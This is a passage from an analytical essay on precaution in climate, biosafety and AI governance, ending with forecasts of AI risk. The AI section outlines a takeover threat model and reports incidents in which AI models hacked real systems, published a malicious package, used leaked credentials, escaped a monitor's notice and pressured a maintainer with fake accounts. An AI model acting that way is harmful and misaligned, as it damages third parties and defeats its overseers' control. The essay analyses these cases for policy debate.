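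The difficulty with their argument is that nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the emissions caused by what its people consumed, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Almer and Winkler (2017) compared major emitters that had targets with weighted averages of countries without targets whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. They found very little evidence that the targets had reduced emissions.

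A shallow treaty with many members can still do more than a deep one with few. In the example above, ten members with a depth of 1 cut an extra 10 tonnes between them, while three members with a depth of 3 cut only 9, and some of those 9 tonnes may reappear in countries outside the treaty. A shallow treaty may also deepen, as the ozone regime did. In a later article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a treaty usually ends up deeper if the most willing states write the rules and admit others gradually. That approach suits a trade bloc, which outsiders want to join, but is much less promising for emissions, because outsiders benefit from the members' cuts anyway.

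### What Paris makes binding

The 2015 Paris Agreement put participation first. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. As Just Security explains, each party designs its own emissions plan and updates it every five years, and each update should be more ambitious than the last.

Parties have a legal duty to prepare, submit and renew these pledges, and to pursue domestic measures to achieve them. They must also report regularly on their emissions and progress. They have no legal duty to meet the target. If a state pledges to halve its emissions but cuts them by only 30%, that does not in itself break the agreement. The state would break it by failing to submit a new pledge.

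American politics shaped this design. In the last hours of the negotiations, the United States objected to an article saying that richer countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, and the word was changed to "should". This let President Obama join without the approval of the Senate, which had rejected Kyoto's terms in advance.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted these duties more strictly in a unanimous advisory opinion. It rejected the argument by large emitters, including the United States, that the treaties left each state almost free to decide how much to cut. *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* explains that the Court found a state's discretion over its pledge to be "limited". Each pledge must be more demanding than the last and reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and together the pledges must be capable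 of achieving the temperature goal, which the Court took to be 1.5°C.

A state must also make a serious effort to carry out its pledge. The state that cut emissions by 30% might therefore be in breach if it had spent those years subsidising coal, but not if it had done everything it reasonably could. The Court interpreted the 1992 convention similarly, holding that richer states do not meet their duty to adopt policies if they do so "as a mere formality". The opinion is not binding, though judges and lawyers are likely to treat it as authoritative.

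Precaution played a fairly small part in the Court's reasoning. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the precautionary principle guides how the climate treaties are interpreted but creates no separate obligation under them. The Court justified its strict standard mainly on the ground that science had "indisputably established" the risk. The strictest interpretation of these treaties therefore came 33 years after Article 3.3, when scientists had removed most of the doubt that the article was written to address.

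### American withdrawals and the emissions gap

The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice. It joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, the date given in a formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). It is also leaving the 1992 convention, which requires only a year's notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the date of that departure as 27 February 2027. The Court found that states outside the climate treaties still have a duty under customary law to prevent serious harm to the climate, but it has no police force to enforce that duty.

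| | Binding duties | Emission targets | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework Convention (1992) | Adopt policies and report | An aim, for richer states | Ratified in 1992, leaves in February 2027 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Keep emissions within fixed limits | Binding, for richer states | Signed but never ratified |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Renew pledges, pursue measures and report | Chosen by each state, with no duty to reach them | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left in 2026 |

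Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares states' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. Its October 2026 report puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, almost the same as in 2024. *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), by IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the report, gives projected warming as 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if states deliver their pledges.

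UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid overshooting 1.5°C. Its most ambitious remaining path peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but national pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

This gap shows that the pledges together fall short of the Court's standard, but it doesn't show which states are in breach. Each state can say that its own pledge is fair and that others should do more. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments collectively fell short in much the same way.

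### Too early or too late?

Some people conclude from this history that Kyoto's binding targets were premature and drove away states whose help was essential. Others think the mistake was going decades without binding targets for every large emitter, while emissions grew and the task became harder.

Some good evidence supports the first view. The United States ratified the framework convention and joined Paris, neither of which set binding targets, but it never ratified Kyoto, which did. Canada left Kyoto when its target became expensive, and joined Paris four years later.

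However, the senators objected in 1997 that developing countries had no limits and that the cost might be too high. They did not ask for a delay until the science improved. By 2015 the science was much stronger, and the United States still would not accept a binding target. It has since left the Paris Agreement, so avoiding binding targets may help bring a state into an agreement without keeping it there.

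The second view is based on the growth in emissions. The Court cites an IPCC finding that 42% of all human emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came after 1990. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of UNEP's report, expresses this view in Shah (2026), *Five Facts You Need To Know*, saying that "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions". According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the earlier plan to stay near 1.5°C required emissions to fall by 5% a year from 2019. Because of the delay, they now have to fall by 5.7% a year for a decade just to reach the path with the higher peak. That path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which may not be possible.

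Yet Kyoto might not have prevented much of this even if every richer state had kept it. If those states produced 60% of the world's emissions in 1990, a 5% cut in their emissions would have reduced the total by 3%. Emissions were growing by 1.7% a year, so less than two years' growth would have cancelled the cut. China, which had no target, roughly quadrupled its carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2019. Only a much deeper and broader treaty could have made a large difference, and none was on offer.

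Some costs have fallen. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, so a tonne of carbon dioxide from electricity is now much cheaper to avoid, although there are more tonnes to cut and less time to cut them. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at 1.7%, they would now be roughly 5 billion tonnes a year higher. Projected warming under current policies has also fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, although the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that the latest pledges had "barely moved the needle". Supporters of the Paris Agreement can cite the slower growth and the lower projection, but cheap solar power would probably have slowed emissions without the agreement.

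The reason solar power became cheap could help decide between the two views. Germany began paying generous prices for it in 2000, and the market this created helped manufacturers cut their costs. If Germany did this largely because of its Kyoto target, then an early binding limit did much more good, even with few members, than one would infer from the compliance figures. The case for early targets is weaker if Germany would have done it anyway.

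Evidence of how states act when they are penalized for staying out would also help. Kyoto was early, exempted fast-growing emitters and let members leave without penalty, so its failure can't show which of these mattered most. The European Union has begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. If other countries respond by adopting serious carbon prices of their own, that would suggest that weak enforcement hurt Kyoto more than bad timing did. If they retaliate or sell their goods elsewhere, that would strengthen the claim that binding limits drive states away.

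## Biosafety: the right to refuse an uncertain technology

The ozone and climate treaties try to limit what countries release into the air. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000, instead lets each state decide whether to admit genetically modified organisms, and a state may refuse them while the science is unsettled. Scientists have since gathered a great deal of evidence about modified crops, most of it reassuring, so the protocol is a chance to study the downsides of precaution when a danger turns out to be smaller than people feared.

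The protocol belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 framework convention. The convention's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* recounts that parties were required to consider whether they needed rules on modified organisms, and that in 1995 they agreed to negotiate some. The protocol entered into force on 11 September 2003, according to Global Issues' *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024). It now has more than 170 parties.

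### Advance informed agreement

The protocol covers living organisms with a new combination of genes produced by modern biotechnology. Under the definitions in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), a modified soybean counts because it can reproduce, but the oil pressed from it does not. The protocol does not cover most modified organisms used as human medicines.

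The strictest procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism that someone intends to release into the importing country's environment, such as seed for planting. It has four steps:

1. The exporting state notifies the importing state in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice describes the organism, the modification and the intended use, and includes an existing risk assessment. It also discloses any ban in the exporting country.
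2. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will follow its own law or the protocol's procedure.
3. The importing state ensures that someone assesses the risk, and can make the exporter do the work and pay for it. The assessors identify new traits that might cause harm, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and recommend whether to accept the risk.
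4. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, the importing state approves the shipment, refuses it, asks for more information or sets itself a later deadline. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval.

The importing state's silence never counts as consent. Time spent waiting for information it has requested does not count toward its deadline, and the protocol sets no maximum for extensions. A slow or understaffed government can therefore keep a product out without ever deciding that it is dangerous.

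Most of the trade is in grain for food, animal feed or processing, which is subject to lighter rules. A state that approves such a crop for domestic use must tell the others within 15 days through a shared database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Each importing state then decides under its own law whether to accept the crop.

Article 10.6 covers seed and other organisms for release, and Article 11.8 covers grain, in nearly identical wording. Under both, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate". The protocol cites Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as its basis, but unlike that principle, these articles don't require the possible harm to be serious or irreversible, or the refusal to be cost-effective. Neither article requires a state to refuse anything. An annex adds that a lack of knowledge does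 not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk or an absence of risk.

The protocol is binding, but it mainly requires states to follow a procedure. A government could approve every crop it was offered and still comply fully, provided it assessed each one properly. No article caps how many modified organisms a country may develop, plant or sell.

This design avoids most of the free-riding that troubles climate treaties. A country that refuses modified seed gets most of the protection itself, whatever its neighbours do. It gives up little by joining, which probably helps explain why so many states joined.

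### The exporters stay out

Negotiators had meant to finish in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Six exporting countries known as the Miami Group (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States) blocked the deal. They feared that importers would use scientific doubt as an excuse to protect their own farmers. They also objected to the cost of keeping modified and ordinary grain apart, since grain from thousands of farms mixes in the same silos and ships. The compromise a year later kept the precautionary articles but moved grain to the lighter procedure. Exporters only had to declare that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms, and negotiators left the details for later.

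Uruguay eventually joined, but the other five have not. The United States cannot join until it ratifies the Convention on Biological Diversity, which it signed in 1993. Brazil, one of the largest growers of modified crops, is a party, so exporting them does not by itself rule out membership.

The absence of the United States hurt the Cartagena Protocol less than it hurt Kyoto. An American company selling seed in Kenya still has to satisfy Kenyan law, and Article 24 requires trade between parties and non-parties to be consistent with the protocol's objective. But the exporting countries also belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit when a country may refuse their goods.

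### The clash with trade law

The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health requires governments to base restrictions on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to restrict a product provisionally, but the government must seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Cartagena Protocol imposes no such duty on a state that refuses a product because of uncertainty.

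The Cartagena Protocol's drafters could not agree whether it or existing agreements should prevail in a conflict. The preamble states that the protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements, but also that it is not subordinate to them.

The conflict had already begun in June 1999, when the European Union stopped giving final approval to new modified crops without formally announcing a ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. In 2006, in the case usually called *EC-Biotech*, a WTO panel found that the Union had operated a general moratorium until August 2003, causing "undue delay", and that it had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications in dispute. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the Union had already approved. Article 5.7 did not justify these bans, because the Union's own scientists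 had had enough evidence to assess the risks.

The Union argued that the panel should take account of the Cartagena Protocol. The panel held that it did not have to, because the treaty did not bind all WTO members and the three complaining countries had not ratified it. It left open what would happen if every country in a dispute had ratified the treaty. A study group of the UN's International Law Commission criticised the panel's focus on whether a treaty binds all WTO members, since hardly any treaty has exactly the same members as the WTO.

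The Union also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about this and declined to settle it. It also did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale. It faulted Europe only for its delays and for poorly justifying its national bans. A state that promptly refuses a crop on the basis of a risk assessment has a much stronger legal position than one that never answers.

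### What later evidence found

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review of about 900 studies by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. The review also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten these crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people mostly had not, and found no pattern that pointed to harm. A 2010 European Commission summary of 130 research projects similarly concluded that modified organisms were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones.

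More than 300 scientists signed a 2015 statement denying any consensus on safety and calling for more long-term studies. They were right that nobody can prove a whole class of organisms safe, and the National Academies also recommended judging each new crop by its own traits. Still, there is now little evidence that modified food in general makes people ill.

This good record comes from crops that had passed some kind of review. In the 1990s, an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve animal feed, but dropped the project after tests showed that the beans could trigger reactions in people with nut allergies. Because the record excludes rejected products, it can't show that the tests were unnecessary, but it is a strong reason not to refuse products that passed them.

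Refusing modified crops also meant forgoing their benefits. In 2014, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of modified soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, adopting the crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and reduced pesticide use by 37%. The gains came mostly from insect-resistant crops and were larger in developing countries. Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that delaying approval of an insect-resistant cowpea by one year would cost Nigeria $33–46 million and lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. The estimate of deaths varies thirtyfold because it depends heavily on assumptions about what people would have eaten instead.

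### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, many of whom die. The inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, published their first version in 2000. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for general planting.

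Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that regulation had caused most of the delay and was responsible for thousands of cases of death and blindness. The science writer Ed Regis later put much of the blame on the Cartagena Protocol and its version of precaution.

In 2014, Wesseler and the economist David Zilberman used a model of the value of waiting to estimate that India's delay of Golden Rice was rational only if the harms its government feared amounted to at least about $199 million a year. They also estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. If they are right, caution about an unproven danger did enormous harm to people already suffering from vitamin A deficiency. Maximin would have been a poor defence of the delay, since one of Rawls's conditions for using it is that the chooser cares little about the forgone gains. A well-fed European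 loses almost nothing by refusing Golden Rice, but the rice could save the sight or life of a child who lacks vitamin A.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that Golden Rice had been available since about 2000. The first version produced too little beta-carotene to be much use, and researchers did not announce a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. They then had to breed the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The line they first chose yielded poorly in trials, and when Indian scientists crossed it into a popular local variety, the plants were stunted because the inserted genes had disrupted a gene that controls growth. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these failures, more than protesters or regulators, explained why farmers still had no Golden Rice.

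Breeders switched to another line and applied for approval in the Philippines in 2017, so the formal review took about four of the twenty-one years. Regulation had also caused delays before then, because developers needed a permit for each field trial, which made it impractical to take many lines through the process. Protesters destroyed one trial in 2013. The number of years of life lost because of regulation is probably well below the 1.4 million and well above zero, but nobody has separated the causes carefully enough to be more exact.

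The protocol in particular is even harder to blame. The Philippines set up its biosafety rules in 1990, ten years before states adopted the protocol, and the main decisions about Golden Rice were about growing it domestically, not importing it. The protocol did encourage many other countries to write biosafety laws, and it made the idea that doubt alone can justify refusal internationally respectable.

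The estimate also has to account for other remedies, which reduced what was lost by waiting for Golden Rice. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without any of the rice, in a period when the government was handing out vitamin capsules.

In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a modified aubergine until their developers could prove them safe. The court relied on a national rule under which judges must apply the precautionary principle when scientific certainty is lacking. This approach is much closer to the Wingspread statement than to the Cartagena Protocol, which leaves states equally free to accept or refuse a modified organism.

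### Harms outside the safety reviews

Defenders of the protocol can accept the medical evidence and still object to the crops. Many modified crops tolerate a weedkiller, so farmers can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. After years of heavy spraying, some weeds evolved resistance, which the National Academies considered a major agricultural problem. But this harm comes from how farmers use the crops, and weeds also evolve resistance to chemicals sprayed on ordinary crops.

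Other objections concern who owns the seeds and what happens to small farmers. Article 26 lets a state consider social and economic effects, but only those that arise from a modified organism's impact on biodiversity, and only if doing so is consistent with its other international obligations. A government that objected only to depending on foreign seed companies would struggle to justify a refusal under this article.

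The strongest defence may be that a country is entitled to choose what it grows, even if its reasons are not scientific. Since 2015 the European Union has let member states ban the planting of approved modified crops on grounds such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them have restricted it in all or part of their territory. These bans do not claim to be about safety, so critics can hardly accuse those states of misreading safety data. But this defence justifies a policy only to the people who chose it and bear its consequences, and Europe's rules also affected poorer countries. When Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a famine in 2002, it said it was worried partly about losing export sales to Europe.

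### Whether the rules changed with the evidence

Farmers elsewhere planted modified crops on well over 100 million hectares, so a country that refused them was unusually well placed to learn from the results without taking the risk. Gans argues that some harms come to light only through use, but this was much less of a problem for such a country than for the first one to try the technology.

The protocol lets such a country change its decision but gives it little reason to do so quickly. Under Article 12, an importing state may revise a decision at any time in light of new scientific information. An exporter can request a review if new evidence appears, and the state must reply with reasons within 90 days, but it can still refuse the import.

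Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, soon after a French study reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later because the results were inconclusive. The government did not lift the ban until October 2022, during a severe drought, and opponents then challenged that decision in court. If the ban had been set to expire unless the government renewed it, ministers would have had to review the evidence much sooner.

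The parties could also have relaxed the rules together. Article 7.4 lets them waive advance informed agreement for organisms they judge unlikely to cause harm, but they exempted none in the protocol's first two decades. Article 35 requires them to evaluate the protocol at least every five years. These evaluations have produced guidance and training, and in 2010 the parties added a separate treaty on liability for damage, but the original articles have not changed. Preparatory talks took up the review again in August 2026 and produced a recommendation on it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026).

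### Gene drives

The parties' most important recent work concerns a technology that a country cannot keep out by refusing a shipment. An animal normally passes any one copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose a drive works perfectly, does its carriers no harm and starts with a share q of the gene copies in a population that mates at random. In the next generation its share is

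1 − (1 − q)²

If q starts at 1%, it reaches about 72% after seven generations and over 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Real drives are less efficient, and the target species can evolve resistance, but mosquito generations last only weeks.

Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Modified mosquitoes released in one country could spread to neighbours that had refused them, and might be impossible to recall. One country's refusal could also leave its neighbours with malaria they wanted to eliminate. Advance informed agreement was designed for deliberate shipments, such as seed. For organisms that cross a border unintentionally, the protocol requires states to take preventive measures and to notify and consult the affected countries, but it gives those countries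 no veto.

At a meeting in Egypt in 2018, the parties to the parent convention called for precaution before any release of gene-drive organisms. Third World Network's *Risk assessment and risk management (Agenda Item 6)* (2024), a briefing by a campaign group, notes that the decision's conditions also cover experimental releases. Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* reported at the time that the decision also called on governments to seek the consent of indigenous and local peoples. Opponents of the technology celebrated the decision, although it set conditions for releases and did not ban them.

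The protocol's parties then commissioned the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional voluntary guidance materials to support case-by-case risk assessments* (2024), which they welcomed in Cali, Colombia, that year. In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research called the outcome a turning point. According to *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered gene drives welcomed* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2024), critics found the guidance not precautionary enough and raised possible conflicts of interest. No state has to follow the guidance, and in April 2026 the Convention on Biological Diversity invited reports from those who had tried using it on its page *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*.

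The parties met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, and had adopted eight decisions under the protocol by the end of the first week, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists risk assessment of modified organisms and synthetic biology among the subjects settled at the conference, but does not give the terms. Governments had disagreed about risk assessment at talks a year earlier, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The convention's draft from those talks still contained rival proposals, one to set up a new expert group and another to expand training using existing guidance. Neither would have required a state to get its neighbours' agreement before releasing a gene drive.

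## Does AI risk meet the conditions for worst-case reasoning?

Governments that refused genetically modified crops feared a harm that has mostly not appeared, and their refusal hurt some people who needed the benefits. Whether an AI treaty would repeat that mistake depends on how well AI meets the conditions for worst-case reasoning: a catastrophe is realistic, there are no reliable probabilities, and restraint sacrifices little. It also depends on timing, because a government that can count on a clear warning can safely wait for it.

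### Is the catastrophe realistic?

The most discussed route to extinction is a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended, a problem researchers call misalignment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for a worldwide halt on this ground. Their argument has roughly four steps:

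1. Companies build a superintelligence that can pursue goals over long periods.
2. It ends up with goals that nobody chose. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. An automated process sets billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read a goal off those numbers or edit it directly.
3. The developers fail to find and fix the problem in time.
4. The system takes control, and people die, either because it acts to stop them from building a rival or as a side effect of whatever it is doing.

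As evidence for the middle steps, Scher and colleagues cite easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still trick models into producing material that developers tried to block, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. These failures show that developers have imperfect control, but not that a more capable model would turn against people. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a main point of debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

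The evidence for AI risk is of a weaker kind than the evidence negotiators had at Montreal. Chemists could measure in a laboratory how chlorine destroys ozone, but nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists. Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026; not the Barrett who studies the economics of treaties) examined a book-length version of the extinction argument as a hard case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They found that where uncertainty is greatest, a safety argument may have to rest on theory instead of direct measurement. Theory is probably enough to meet Gardiner's condition, which requires a believable mechanism, but the second and fourth steps remain matters of judgement.

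Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* provided some direct evidence on the third step in 2026. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told each model to find secret information on a target machine and said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

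Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's researchers altered the evidence at points in the record and reran the model from there. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

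These incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do real damage while pursuing a task it was given, and that its developer can fail to anticipate it. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight, and the models were running without the safeguards on its public products. That assessment does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Deceiving a stranger to finish a task is worse than recklessness, but it falls far short of seizing control of a country.

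The incidents are weaker evidence that AI will prove uncontrollable if they were likely to happen anyway. Suppose they had a 90% chance of happening if AI will prove uncontrollable and a 60% chance if it won't, since early versions of a technology often have dangerous faults. Someone who started with a 5% chance of uncontrollable AI should then move to about 7%.

Most experts who give a number put the probability of catastrophe well below 50% but well above zero. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. On one question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven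 record of accurate prediction) estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI advances.

Individual researchers sometimes give much higher estimates. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, gave his in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects others, including one attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

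| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | Median 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year | Closer to 10% than 1% |
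| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The rows describe different events. The researchers surveyed in 2023 would have included AI rule over a healthy but powerless humanity in their estimates, but the 2026 panel would not. Still, if the typical specialist puts the probability of a danger at a few per cent, a government can't dismiss it as far-fetched.

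### Deep uncertainty or ordinary disagreement?

People who disagree about an ordinary risk, such as next year's inflation, can usually come closer to agreement by sharing what they know or checking whose past forecasts came true. Neither method has worked well for AI risk.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast the dangers humanity faces this century, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive argument. According to the summary on the Longterm Wiki, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, estimates of the chance of extinction caused by AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the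 95th.

Track records have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that might not have helped much, because skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

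Survey results also depend on who answers. When researchers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University almost the same question as in the 2023 survey, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who attends such events, though the wording had also changed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom".

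But some of this is ordinary disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in experts' forecasts about AI into two parts. About half came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So the typical panellist isn't certain of a view that the others reject. However, that result covers all the panel's questions, most of which are easier to forecast than extinction.

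The panel's answers also suggest that part of the dispute about catastrophe is really a dispute about speed. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and let r be the chance of rapid progress. Using the medians in the table, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is

2% × (1 − r) + 10% × r

This exceeds 3.6%, the illustrative threshold for joining the permanent treaty, when r exceeds 20%. A government that accepts the panel's medians can therefore replace a question about the end of the world with one it can investigate, about the pace of research.

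AI arguably presents the milder kind of deep uncertainty. Informed people can defend a range of probabilities, perhaps from well under 1% to some tens of per cent, but not a single figure. That fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule much better than pure maximin, but the choice of which experts to include then largely determines the answer.

Much less is known about how far a particular treaty would reduce the danger, which is the figure a government most needs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is not yet known how well they do on conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. "How likely is catastrophe if states sign this treaty?" is a conditional question about something that has never happened.

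### How fast, and with how much warning?

Extinction and permanent disempowerment are both irreversible. Whether there would still be time to act once the danger was clear depends on how quickly AI improves, and opinions about that speed changed sharply in November 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and that it guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive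 forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Their simpler calculations, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates for the automated researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

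All these forecasts rely on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic had METR remove most of the material that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

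Forecasters who expect slower progress mostly doubt that the acceleration will compound. In Patel's discussion, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years using a fixed stock of computer chips and data. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

A simple example shows why they can expect such different futures from the same speed-up. Suppose the next big improvement in AI takes 12 months. If each improvement speeds up research enough that the next takes 70% as long, ten of them take a little over three years. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the AI gets better, so that each improvement takes 10% longer than the last, ten take about sixteen years. One doubling in speed at one company doesn't show which case we are in.

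The expert panel expected even slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which implies overall chances of roughly 20% and 40%. But the experts answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report, and they may have been too cautious. They expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

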